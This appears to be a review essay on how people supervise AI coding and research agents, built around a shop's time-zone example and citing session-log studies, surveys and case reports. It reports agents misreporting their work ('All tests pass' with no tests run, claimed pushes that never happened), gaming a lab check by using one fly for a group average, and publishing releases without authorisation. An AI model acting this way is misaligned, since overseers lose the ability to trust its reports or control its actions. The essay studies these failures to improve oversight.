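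Atlas displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and each ruled-out direction has a stated reason. Clicking a point in the tree opens a card that explains the step and links to related papers, experiments and findings. Readers who doubt a finding can also follow the links back to the decision behind it.

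Fourteen researchers tried Atlas on runs about their own questions. The runs took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, along with 22 deferred and 6 ruled-out directions. Each participant spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without. Thirteen of the 14 also reported a lower workload with Atlas.

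The ordinary workspace contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out directions as text in the chat, but participants often failed to find them there. This is good evidence that a complete record can still be hard to use. But the Atlas study measured only what people said about their own understanding. It didn't test whether people became more confident when they were wrong, as they did with a clearer display in the last Magentic-UI study.

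Six participants kept using Atlas for about a week. The chat summary had led one of them to think an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended data. Two others looked for the reasoning behind a branch but found only the sequence of steps.

A tree like this can show an alternative only if the agent considered it. In an illustration of how Atlas works, a researcher finds that the agent scored answers by exact wording, which he thinks is too strict for the task. The tree has no branch for the choice of scoring method, so he has to open the experiment to see it.

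### What gets lost between agents

All these systems become harder to use when agents delegate to other agents. Vispute and Kadam leave multi-agent records to future work, and the developers of Atlas point out that an outcome may result from an exchange between agents rather than from any one agent's decision.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which delegation includes dividing up tasks, transferring authority and responsibility, setting clear limits on each role, and making the delegator's intent clear. When the owner's agent tells a helper to "write the daily sales query", it also hands over the authority to decide what counts as a day, probably without either agent noticing.

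Agents can omit needed details when they delegate work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents. In its own system, a coordinating agent assigns the coding to helpers. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator had information about a data field the helper needed but did not pass it on. Most of these cases involved compliance reviews, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44, although harder tasks may explain part of that difference. In the shop example, the owner might mention New York time to the first agent and still get UTC from the helper, which could truthfully record that its instruction named no time zone.

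Each agent condenses what it receives before passing it up. If a helper records 16 interpretive choices and three successive summaries each keep half of the entries, the owner sees only two. The halving rate is invented for illustration. Two entries might be enough if every agent could tell which ones mattered most to the owner.

Current designs do little to prevent this. In the design that *Context Cartography* (2026) examines, helpers condense their results automatically, and users cannot set how much they keep. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the agent in charge of a subtask reports a summary, references to evidence and whether it resolved the subtask. If it runs out of time, it also lists any outstanding gaps. A helper that guessed UTC would have no gap to list, so it would report the query as resolved.

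The best measurement of such losses comes from Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules, each of which a designer can explain in 300 characters. One agent played eight rounds of a game and remembered everything. In a second arrangement, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Scores ran from 0 to 5. If *M* is the average score of the agent with a memory in rounds five to eight, *R* that of the chain, and *S* that of an agent with no information, the share of learning that the chain lost is

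(M − R) / (M − S)

For gpt-6.1-sol this was (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96), or 26%. Across six models it ranged from 19% to 48%.

Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note, not from the notes being short. On the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol lost the most, the chain scored 1.65. When the writer of each note could also read the full record of all earlier rounds, the score rose to 3.47, although the notes did not get longer. Agents that received the full record instead of a note scored 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24. Writing each note from the previous one therefore caused about 70% of the loss. The figure was 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for a weaker model. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help, with a score of 1.57.

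Liu's results also suggest that halving the entries at each step is too pessimistic for facts that an agent has already written down. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. At that rate, about 70% of the rules would survive three steps. However, each agent also played a round itself and may have rediscovered some rules. It also had a strong reason to pass them on, since the next player needed them to win. An agent writing a sales summary has less reason to include the definition of a day, because the summary is readable without it. When a rule was missing from one note, it appeared in the next only about 14% of the time.

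An entry can also stay in the record but be weakened until it no longer reads as a requirement. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requirements such as "a security review must approve this summary before anyone sends it". In every test, a first agent had correctly identified the missing approval, and the task was then passed in a written handoff to an agent that could act. When the requirement was passed on directly, it was always preserved. After compression through several simulated stages, it was weakened or missing in 97.2% of cases, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. When the compression preserved a fixed set of fields, 27.8% of the requirements were weakened and the last agent chose no forbidden actions.

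These percentages don't measure how often real agents weaken requirements, because the tasks were synthetic, the researchers chose forms of handoff likely to cause the problem, and a single model response simulated all the stages of compression. The effects of the repairs are more informative. Without any repair, agents chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of one set of tests. Restoring only the description of what was missing left the rate at 73.4%, while restoring only the stop label reduced it to zero. If the helper's entry is "UTC assumed; confirm before sending totals to the accountant" and a summary keeps only "UTC assumed", the owner loses the protection of the instruction to confirm.

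Both studies favour keeping the original entries where later agents can read them. Liu recommends storing the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. AFS partly does this, since each agent reads the earlier agents' files directly. But its coordinator, which talks to the person, receives only counts and one-line summaries. In the shop, every helper could add its entries to one shared file, and the final message could link to it.

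### Defaults that nobody chose

A lost or unread entry usually does little harm by itself, but Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give a reason to consider many such entries together. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose their influence over society's main systems, to a catastrophic degree, through small steps. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an AI with hostile aims. If so, a reviewer who looks only for a single bad decision would miss the problem.

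Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole societies, but unread defaults could contribute to the problem they describe, as the shop illustrates. In January the agent assumes UTC and records it, but the owner doesn't read the entry. In February another agent searches for a definition of a business day, finds January's report and follows it. Because it can now cite that report as evidence, it may no longer list UTC as an assumption. By summer, the stock orders and staff rota depend on the same totals. Each agent has acted reasonably and the owner has saved a few minutes each morning, but nobody has decided how the shop should define a day.

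One step in this account, past approval taking the place of present permission, has some experimental support. When Sun and colleagues had the handoff mention a similar earlier case or exception, the current requirement was no longer treated as binding in 38.3% of tests. That experiment covered only a single handoff, however, and none of the prototypes has tracked the same people long enough to show whether their influence declines.

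*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls or society reacts, the slow decline may stop. Similarly, a shop's accountant might ask why January's totals don't match the bank statements, and the owner might finally settle the time zone question.

A simpler reply is that people have always lived with defaults they didn't choose, and the owner probably never chose UTC for the database either. Leaving small matters to others frees attention for larger ones, and the owner loses little influence as long as they can still find and change a default that turns out to matter. This reply is convincing for a time zone in one report, but weaker once other work depends on the default and no record shows that it began as a guess.

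Software could at least keep that fact visible. AFS lets knowledge from one project reach others only through a separate promotion step, because the team found that a shared store otherwise fills with entries "nobody vouched for". The sales agent could similarly label UTC "assumed in January, never confirmed", and the agent in February could copy the label along with the time zone.

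## Evidence from real coding sessions

Most people who leave an agent working don't have these prototypes. They come back to an ordinary final message and use it to decide what to check. Some developers have published logs of their sessions with agents, so researchers can compare the final messages with what the agents did. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released figures on how customers supervise their agents. Unlike most of the experiments, these sources describe people pursuing their own goals.

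### Measuring a report against the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat, a public collection. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions. They compared the agent's stated plan, the action log and the self-report, which they took to be the last message of the session. They sorted every planned step, tool call and reported action into six types, including reading, writing and executing (running commands or tests).

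Suppose the session on the sales report looked like this.

| | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the orders table, write the query, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Action log | Reads the orders table, reads the settings file, writes the query, reads an old report, rewrites the query, writes the page layout | read, read, write, read, write, write |
| Self-report | "I wrote the query and ran the tests." | write, execute |

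Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. The claim about the query matches one of the six actions and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is 5/6, or 83%.

Recoverability measures how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. A language model lists the types of action the report implies, here one write and one execute. Only the write is in the log, so half of the list is right, and the list covers one in six logged actions. The score is the harmonic mean of 1/2 and 1/6, which is 0.25.

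Divergence measures how far the work departed from the plan. Let P be the plan, L the log and R the report, and let LCS be the length of the longest series of action types that two of them share in the same order, ignoring anything in between. Divergence is then

1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where |P| is the number of planned steps. The log contains a read followed by a write but no test run, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

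The repair index shows whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. "Repair" refers to smoothing over the story, not to fixing code. The formula is

[LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|

Both reported actions occur in order in the plan but only one occurs in the log, so the index is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. A negative value would mean that the report matched the log more closely than the plan.

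### How much of the work the reports covered

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. The average recoverability score was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

These figures sound worse than they are, because they mostly reflect how short the reports were. The matching procedure linked each claim to at most one action, so "I edited all 39 files" could account for only one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report of that length could refer to at most 6.8% of the actions, however carefully the agent wrote it. Recoverability has a similar ceiling. A list of four correct action types would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, close to the observed median of 0.14.

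Using only the last message also lowers the figures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of sessions that includes SWE-chat. The Claude Code sessions in that set had a median of five messages from the developer. If the agent's last message answers only the fifth request, the comparison counts all the work on the first four as omitted, even if the agent reported it at the time.

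The researchers also tried to measure how often reports claimed things that had not happened. When simple matching rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. The researchers checked the model by judging 99 of these claims by hand. They agreed with it on 56% of them, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, while the researchers judged 36% to be.

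The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The failed check also affects the omission figure, because the same model supplied over half of the verdicts used to link claims to actions. The model usually erred in the agent's favour, so better judgments would probably have raised the omission figure.

In the hand-checked sample, one agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could mark any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified. An owner who reads "All tests pass" would then at least learn that no tests had run.

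The body of the paper reports that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. In a session of 59 actions, that is about one more unmentioned action. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it's far too small for an owner to use as a warning sign. The omission result contradicts the abstract, which states that neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether the session later needed human correction.

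### Reports that lean towards the plan

Fewer than half of the sessions contained both a log and a plan that the researchers could extract. In these sessions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and the average divergence was 0.36. Both figures are probably too high, because a model extracted the plans, and a hand check found that about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when divergence was greater. Agents often have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as something they learn from reading the code.

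An approved plan is therefore a poor record of what the agent did, and the final message may not mention the dropped steps.

The repair index was positive in only 38.7% of sessions, meaning that the report resembled the plan more than the work, and the median was zero. But the index rose as the work diverged from the plan, by 0.77 between no divergence and complete divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back towards those plans.

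Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any series of actions that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be above zero. The highest possible value rises as more planned steps go missing from the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, which barely changed the result but doesn't remove this limit. They could have tested for its effect by pairing each plan and log with a report from another session and measuring how much of the slope remained. Until someone does that, the drift towards the plan is plausible but its size is unknown.

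### Why a missing action is not a missing assumption

In the example, suppose the agent had instead reported, "I wrote the query. It groups orders by UTC date because the orders table uses UTC." Omission would still be 83%, since the report covers one action in six, but the owner would learn about the choice they most need to know about. An agent could also reduce omission to zero by listing all six actions without ever mentioning the time zone.

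The other measures also miss the choice. If the plan was to write a query in New York time and the agent wrote one in UTC, both steps count as "write" and divergence is zero. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted claims into actions, outcomes and things the agent had not done, but had no category for how the agent interpreted the instruction. Their study therefore does not estimate how many guesses agents leave unstated.

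A report of all 59 actions would be as hard to read as the log, so a low rate of omitted actions isn't desirable in itself. The owner doesn't need to know that the agent opened the settings file unless an entry depends on it.

### When developers object

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Some developers worked with an agent inside a code editor, and others from the command line. The researchers looked for problems, including interpretive choices by the agent that had gone wrong. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 episodes and confirmed 93%.

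The model then labelled each episode with one or more kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a stated rule | 38% | Keeps asking for confirmation after the developer told it to stop |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 27% | Builds endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreports its own work | 23% | Claims that an upload succeeded when it had failed |
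| Writes faulty code | 18% | Breaks something that worked before |
| Misdiagnoses the project | 12% | Blames stored temporary files for a fault in one source file |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10% | Changes code in reply to a question |
| Makes an error in running a command | 3% | Uses a wrong file path |

The second row is closest to the time-zone problem. In 44% of those episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the instruction and the agent filled it with something plausible but wrong. These cases, in which an agent's guess about the instruction led to an objection, make up about 12% of all episodes, or roughly 1,900. In the largest group, the developer had already stated the rule, so an assumption record wouldn't have prevented those failures, although an honest self-report would have revealed some of them.

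Tang and colleagues report that 91% of visible resolutions required the developer to push back. The method makes a high figure nearly inevitable, because an episode enters the data only if a developer objected. Mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained aren't counted, so the figure doesn't show that agents almost never correct themselves. Only 1,504 episodes, or 9%, had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the objection in 1,376 of them, the developer took over in 83, and the agent corrected itself in 45. The outcome of the remaining episodes is unknown, because developers rarely write back to confirm that something now works.

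The frequency of objections also depends on how an objection is defined. Tang and colleagues found one episode for every 20 developer messages in command-line sessions and one for every eight in editors. They also cite Baumann and colleagues, who created SWE-chat and reported that users push back in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues' count is much lower, probably because they required stricter evidence and treated a repeated complaint as one episode.

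Episodes became less frequent over the period, but broken rules and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. Command-line sessions also became more common in later months, but both shares rose within the editor and command-line groups as well. The rise in the share of inaccurate self-reports within each group could be due to chance. If the trend is real, agents' final messages are improving more slowly than the code they describe.

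### How much could still be undone

Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of episodes caused only lost effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversible damage to the code or system, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent went beyond what it was authorised to do, for example by publishing a release without confirmation.

These proportions come from people who were there to object, often within minutes, so they would not include a mistake that an accountant discovered long afterwards. Tang and colleagues warn that developers deal with the problems before they spread, and that this protection probably won't last as agents work for longer in the background. There is some sign of this in the command-line sessions, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. When an episode in those sessions did damage, the damage reached systems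 outside the project in 8% of cases, compared with 2% in editors.

Other counts also suggest most single actions can be undone. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 0.3% of tool calls matched a list of irreversible commands, such as one that deletes a folder and its contents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 0.8% of tool calls made through the company's programming interface as irreversible, including calls that sent an e-mail to a customer.

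The 0.3% of actions amounts to 1,148 commands, or one for every five sessions on average, so the percentage understates the risk for someone who reviews whole sessions. A command on the list may be harmless, though, if the agent deletes only its own temporary files. Neither study would count the query in UTC as irreversible, even after the accountant had used its totals.

### Approving, interrupting and being asked

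Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The later announcement of auto mode as the default reports 97%. Neither explains how Anthropic calculated the rate, so the rise may not mean much.

The figures also cover only the prompts that people still see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was safe. Anthropic found stronger evidence of inattention in an experiment where paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

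Interruptions are better evidence about interpretive choices, because a person who stops the agent may be correcting its understanding of the task. Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Use of full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750.

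Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users approving each step in advance and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more intervention no matter how closely they watched. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran without interruption, and the figures don't show how many of those turns anyone was watching.

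In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. People also interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%) or to change the requirements (5%). When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The time-zone question could fall into either group. Claude classified the interruptions and stops, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check its classifications against the sessions because privacy rules prevented them from reading them.

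Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some ability to recognise uncertainty. However, the figures count only the questions Claude asked, not the gaps it passed over. They also predate August 2026, when auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions, started to become the default, so the balance between asking and guessing has probably shifted.

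Most turns in these sessions were much shorter than the shop owner's night. Half of all turns in interactive sessions took less than about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. In most of these sessions, a person could read an assumption within a minute of the agent acting on it, so the data describe close supervision. Anthropic's figures for interactive sessions exclude scripted runs.

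### Several agents at once

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, measured how many agents each person ran at once. During the period studied, 63.9% of individual customers never ran two agents at the same time. The figure for people in client organisations was 67.4%, and most of the rest never ran more than two.

Inside OpenAI, by contrast, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent at a time, and nearly 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point. These figures are peaks, so someone who ran five agents for ten minutes counts the same as someone who does it all day. As The Next Web points out, every number in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits from the product it is measuring.

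OpenAI's staff have unusual access to Codex and encouragement to use it, but their use may also indicate how other customers will come to use it. According to The Next Web, requests for tasks that would take eight hours or more increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Wang and colleagues modelled the problem of agents competing for one person's attention, which was therefore still uncommon among ordinary customers but already familiar at OpenAI.

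### What developers looked at

None of these logs shows whether anybody read the agent's final message. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding out. They recorded the screens of 19 Microsoft employees and asked them to think aloud while they used an agent in the Cursor editor on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests. All the participants had contributed to the projects before.

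The participants watched the agent work in real time for 84% of their prompts. When a response changed code, they examined the changed lines 67% of the time but read the agent's explanation only 31%of the time. They rejected the changes in 10% of cases and generally preferred to ask for improvements. Several found the explanations too long. One missed a link he was looking for because it was buried in a long response, and searched the web for it.

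This suggests that a code comment is a better place to record an assumption. These developers would have seen a comment beside the query, such as "assumes UTC; the instruction names no time zone", about twice as often as the same sentence in the explanation. An owner who doesn't read code would miss the comment, so the agent may need to write the assumption in both places.

Participants did not reliably answer questions at the end of a message either. The agent ended 62% of its responses by suggesting what to do next, and participants replied to only 7% of these suggestions. The suggestions they did answer tended to be more specific. An agent that ends its report with "Let me know if you want any changes" is therefore unlikely to learn about the accountant. It is more likely to find out if it asks "Should January's totals use New York time?"

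Participants often supplied their knowledge of the project only after seeing the agent's attempt. They included it in 49% of prompts asking for new code and 65% of those asking the agent to revise its code. Some of the data analysts studied by Kazemitabaar and colleagues also wanted to see a result first. Participants who gave the agent a whole issue at once succeeded with 38% of their issues, compared with 83% for those who gave it one part at a time. Participants chose their own approach and most of their issues, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

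The study used an agent from early 2025, most participants were new to it, and a researcher was on the call. People working alone probably watch the agent less. Watching also became harder when the agent did more. Participants stopped it in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. The median session in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had 59 actions, spread over several requests, and few people would watch them all at night.

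### What the person would have chosen

A log also can't show what the person would have wanted if the agent had asked. Suppose an agent writes a report in UTC for two owners, one who wants UTC and one who wants New York time but never notices the difference. Both accept the report, and their sessions look identical. Tang and colleagues count only visible objections, so they exclude such cases. They also miss developers who reject the work without comment or correct it by hand, which people are more likely to do with small coding errors than with broken rules.

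Later changes to the code can partly substitute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used them to identify sessions that had needed correction, and Baumann and colleagues found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the versions developers finally saved. But a developer may delete a line because the agent misunderstood the request, because they had a better idea, or because the project moved on. A line's survival is equally weak evidence that the developer agreed with it, since the query in UTC could stay in the shop's code for years because nobody had a reason to look at it.

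Even when an owner corrects a recorded assumption, the log may not show whether recording it worked better than asking about it at the start. Suppose the owner reads the entry and replies "use New York time", which looks like a successful review in the log. The owner may have known this all along, in which case a question at the start would have produced the same report sooner. Or the owner may have formed the preference only on seeing that 212 orders would move to another day. In that case, the owner might have answered an early question with "whatever the database uses", and the recorded guess led to a better decision than asking would have. A researcher would have to talk to the owner to tell these cases apart.

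## Surveys, interviews and case reports

Researchers have asked developers why they checked one thing and ignored another, which session logs don't show. Some developers have also published accounts of their own failures. Both sources depend on what people noticed and remember, so they are likely to miss unstated guesses that nobody discovered.

### What developers say they check

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% said they require approval or a warning before an agent does something risky, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. Only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do.

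Ag	software usually keeps an action log anyway, so the 20% are probably people who treat the log as something to check. The shop owner would need the log to confirm an entry such as "I found no company time-zone setting". If most developers rarely open the log, they have to accept such entries without checking them.

The most common way to review code was to compare it with the requirements, which 63% did, while 56% read the changed lines. This comparison catches code that breaks a requirement, but not a guess about something the requirements omit. For example, the owner's instruction doesn't mention a time zone, so a report in UTC satisfies it.

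Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% of developers said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said that it was about to run a risky command. When instructions are ambiguous, 57% wanted agents to pause; the share was 66% among developers who had stepped in over a misunderstood task and 40% among the rest. This question was about when agents should check in, so the answers don't show how many developers would have accepted a recorded guess instead.

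Requiring people to approve an agent's actions doesn't guarantee that they review them closely. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or changing a production system, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, the figure was still 61%. Some of these approvals may be reasonable, since many actions are familiar and low-risk.

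Developers answered an open question about what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% mentioned agents showing what they do and why (a category that also includes asking instead of guessing), and 19% mentioned being able to undo mistakes. When developers named the one thing they would fix or add, only 13% of 97 answers were about showing the work. Developers seem to value a record mainly as a condition for giving agents more autonomy.

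Most respondents came through LinkedIn posts and referrals, and the others through Prolific, a paid survey site. All of them currently used agents, so the survey missed people who had stopped using them, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues started with 583 submissions and discarded 251 from the LinkedIn group that had been completed in under 13 minutes. This probably removed many careless or automated answers, but perhaps some honest ones too. The main results went in the same direction in both groups. The sample of 203 wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would leave most of these percentages uncertain by five to seven points.

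Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found similar results in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, an interview study of how developers oversee software agents. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, developers sometimes relied on the final output and paid limited attention to the action log. They found unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Cuadron and Gupta found that, in the chains of programming requests they studied, passing the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the code was correct.

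### What a reviewer needs besides being there

Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* with Singh for the research institute Data & Society, so its conclusions aren't independent of those interviews. *The Oversight Fallacy* argues that putting a person into the process achieves little unless that person knows what the system can and can't do, sees enough of what it did, has real control over it, and can intervene in time. According to the report, companies tend to supply the means to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and visibility that people need to use them.

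An assumption record helps reviewers see what an agent assumed. A complete log contains more information but is often too long to use. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

A biology laboratory that tests agents on its own research tasks asked one to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the substitution only when it reviewed how the agent had produced its results.

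In this case, the team found a choice during a late review that was not visible in the output. If the agent had written an entry such as "I used one fly to represent the group", the team could have spotted the choice in seconds. But the team's job was to examine how agents work, while an ordinary user with a plausible result has much less reason to look. The work was also still private, so the team could reject it without consequences.

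Passi and Singh call an agent's account of why it acted a poor substitute for a reliable record, because such accounts can be incomplete or wrong. This objection is weaker against an entry written when the agent makes the choice, if the entry states facts that a person can check, such as which fly the agent used.

They also point out that a reviewer needs time and authority. The shop owner can stop the report, but an employee who reads the same entry may not be allowed to, and can then be blamed for a choice they had no power to change.

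### The case against plan mode

Nadeem, a software developer, started 2026 convinced that planning would become the most important part of building software with AI, and built a desktop application, Nuanced, around that idea. Nuanced pointed out ambiguities and decisions that needed the user's input, turned the answers into a lasting plan and then wrote the code. By September, Nadeem had concluded that this approach had failed (Nadeem, 2026, *Plan mode is dead*).

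Early users had little interest in the long specifications, which were tiring to read because a model had written them. Nuanced then added a guided tour of the important parts, but this put even more text on the screen. People also had to finish thinking before they had seen anything work, because the order of questions, plan, approval and code was fixed. Models had also become better at making sensible assumptions from the existing code, so people had fewer decisions to make.

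Nadeem still thinks people need to understand what agents are building, and that this matters more as people run several agents at once. Nadeem objects only to using plans to get that understanding.

Even a better model can't find a fact that nobody wrote down. It may learn from the code how a shop defines a customer, but not that the shop's accountant needs dates in New York time. Plans give people a chance to supply such facts, and according to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. The failure of Nuanced is good evidence against long specifications, but weaker evidence against a one-page plan for a task whose results are hard to undo.

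Nadeem's complaints about length apply equally to assumption lists. But the complaint about order is a reason to let the agent guess. If people work out what they want by seeing a first attempt, an agent that builds the report in UTC and says so gives the owner something to react to.

### Decisions that look like defaults

Leth (2026), who develops apps with Claude Code, complains in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* that plans arrive looking finished, and that nothing in them shows which parts were decisions and which were defaults or assumptions. The reviewer tidies the details but leaves the overall design as the model set it in the first few seconds.

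Developers could make the agent label every line that the instruction didn't settle. This would help with defaults that the agent recognises, but not when it treats its own inference as an answer, as Claude Code apparently did in the tests by Trinh and colleagues.

Leth's own experience is a better reply, because it shows that an experienced reader can catch an unlabelled default. For an app called Reckon, the model proposed storing the user's categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. Settings don't sync between devices, so the model moved the categories into the app's main data. That change required several others, including a new way to handle deleted categories. After release, it would probably also have required moving existing users' data.

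This is the clearest published example I found of a person catching a stated choice in time, although it rests on Leth's account alone. The proposal named the storage location, and Leth read it before the model built anything on that choice. Leth also knew from earlier apps what to ask, whereas a first-time developer could have approved the same sentence.

Leth missed another assumption in the same app. The model kept proposing ways to handle a user who reached the last step of a form without answering a required question. The screens made this impossible, but Leth and the model decided how to handle it three times, differently each time. Each time the model wrote a test that passed because the test itself created the impossible situation, and the passing tests made the false premise more convincing.

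Leth also warns that the model often changes its answer when a person objects, even if the answer was right. In the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, agents that received mistaken complaints nearly always left their code correct, but they could test it. The sales agent can't run a test to find out which time zone the owner wants. If the owner asks "Are you sure about UTC?" out of curiosity, the agent may change a correct choice. Leth therefore has a rule that the model can't reverse a position only because someone objects and must give its reason for any change.

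### Whether agents should do the reviewing

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues for removing most human review of code. He says agents can now do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge within a team, and that they do it faster and on every change. He considers it a dead end to have agents write code that people must then approve, because agents produce more than people can read, so reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that people step in when that agent reports uncertainty or the change is risky enough.

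The survey lends his description some support. Of the developers surveyed, 69% said line-by-line review can't keep up, and half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Monperrus's case for agents as replacements is weaker. He presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence is scores on tests of software repair, which is a different skill from judging whether finished work is right. Cuadron and Gupta tested agents as reviewers and found that they did little better than chance. Monperrus accepts that a reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models that must agree. But those models could easily all make the same wrong assumption, such as that times are in UTC.

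Monperrus himself concedes the most serious difficulty. He would keep human review for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The time zone is such a requirement, as are many other interpretive choices. Yet a query that groups orders by date looks routine, so the reviewing agent would have no reason to report uncertainty or call a person. The studies Monperrus cites to show that human reviewers rarely find deep defects also found that reviewers often ask about intent, and an agent can't answer those questions from the code.

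His proposal would work better if the writing agent listed its assumptions. Agents could then check the code, while people read only the choices that the instruction left open. People would have less to read, and no agent would have to judge what the owner wanted, but the writing agent would still have to notice when it was guessing.

### A healthcare platform whose operator could not review the code

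*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who had to work without reading the code. She had no formal training in software, but used agents to build and run a platform that handled scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice and helped with notes. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

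She kept control at a few fixed points. She approved or revised the approach before an agent wrote any code. After the tests and a review by a separate agent, she tried each change on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the real one without her approval. The agents had no access to patients' real data. At the end of a session, they could propose lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to keep. That last rule helps keep a guess from gradually being treated as fact. For example, UTC couldn't become the shop's permanent definition of a day unless somebody agreed to it.

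This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page did what she wanted. The worst failures involved things she could learn about only from software. The right-hand column of the table applies the same failures to the sales report.

| What she was told | What was actually happening | A similar failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The backup steps had run | Nobody had established that a usable backup existed | All tests pass, but the totals use the wrong time zone |
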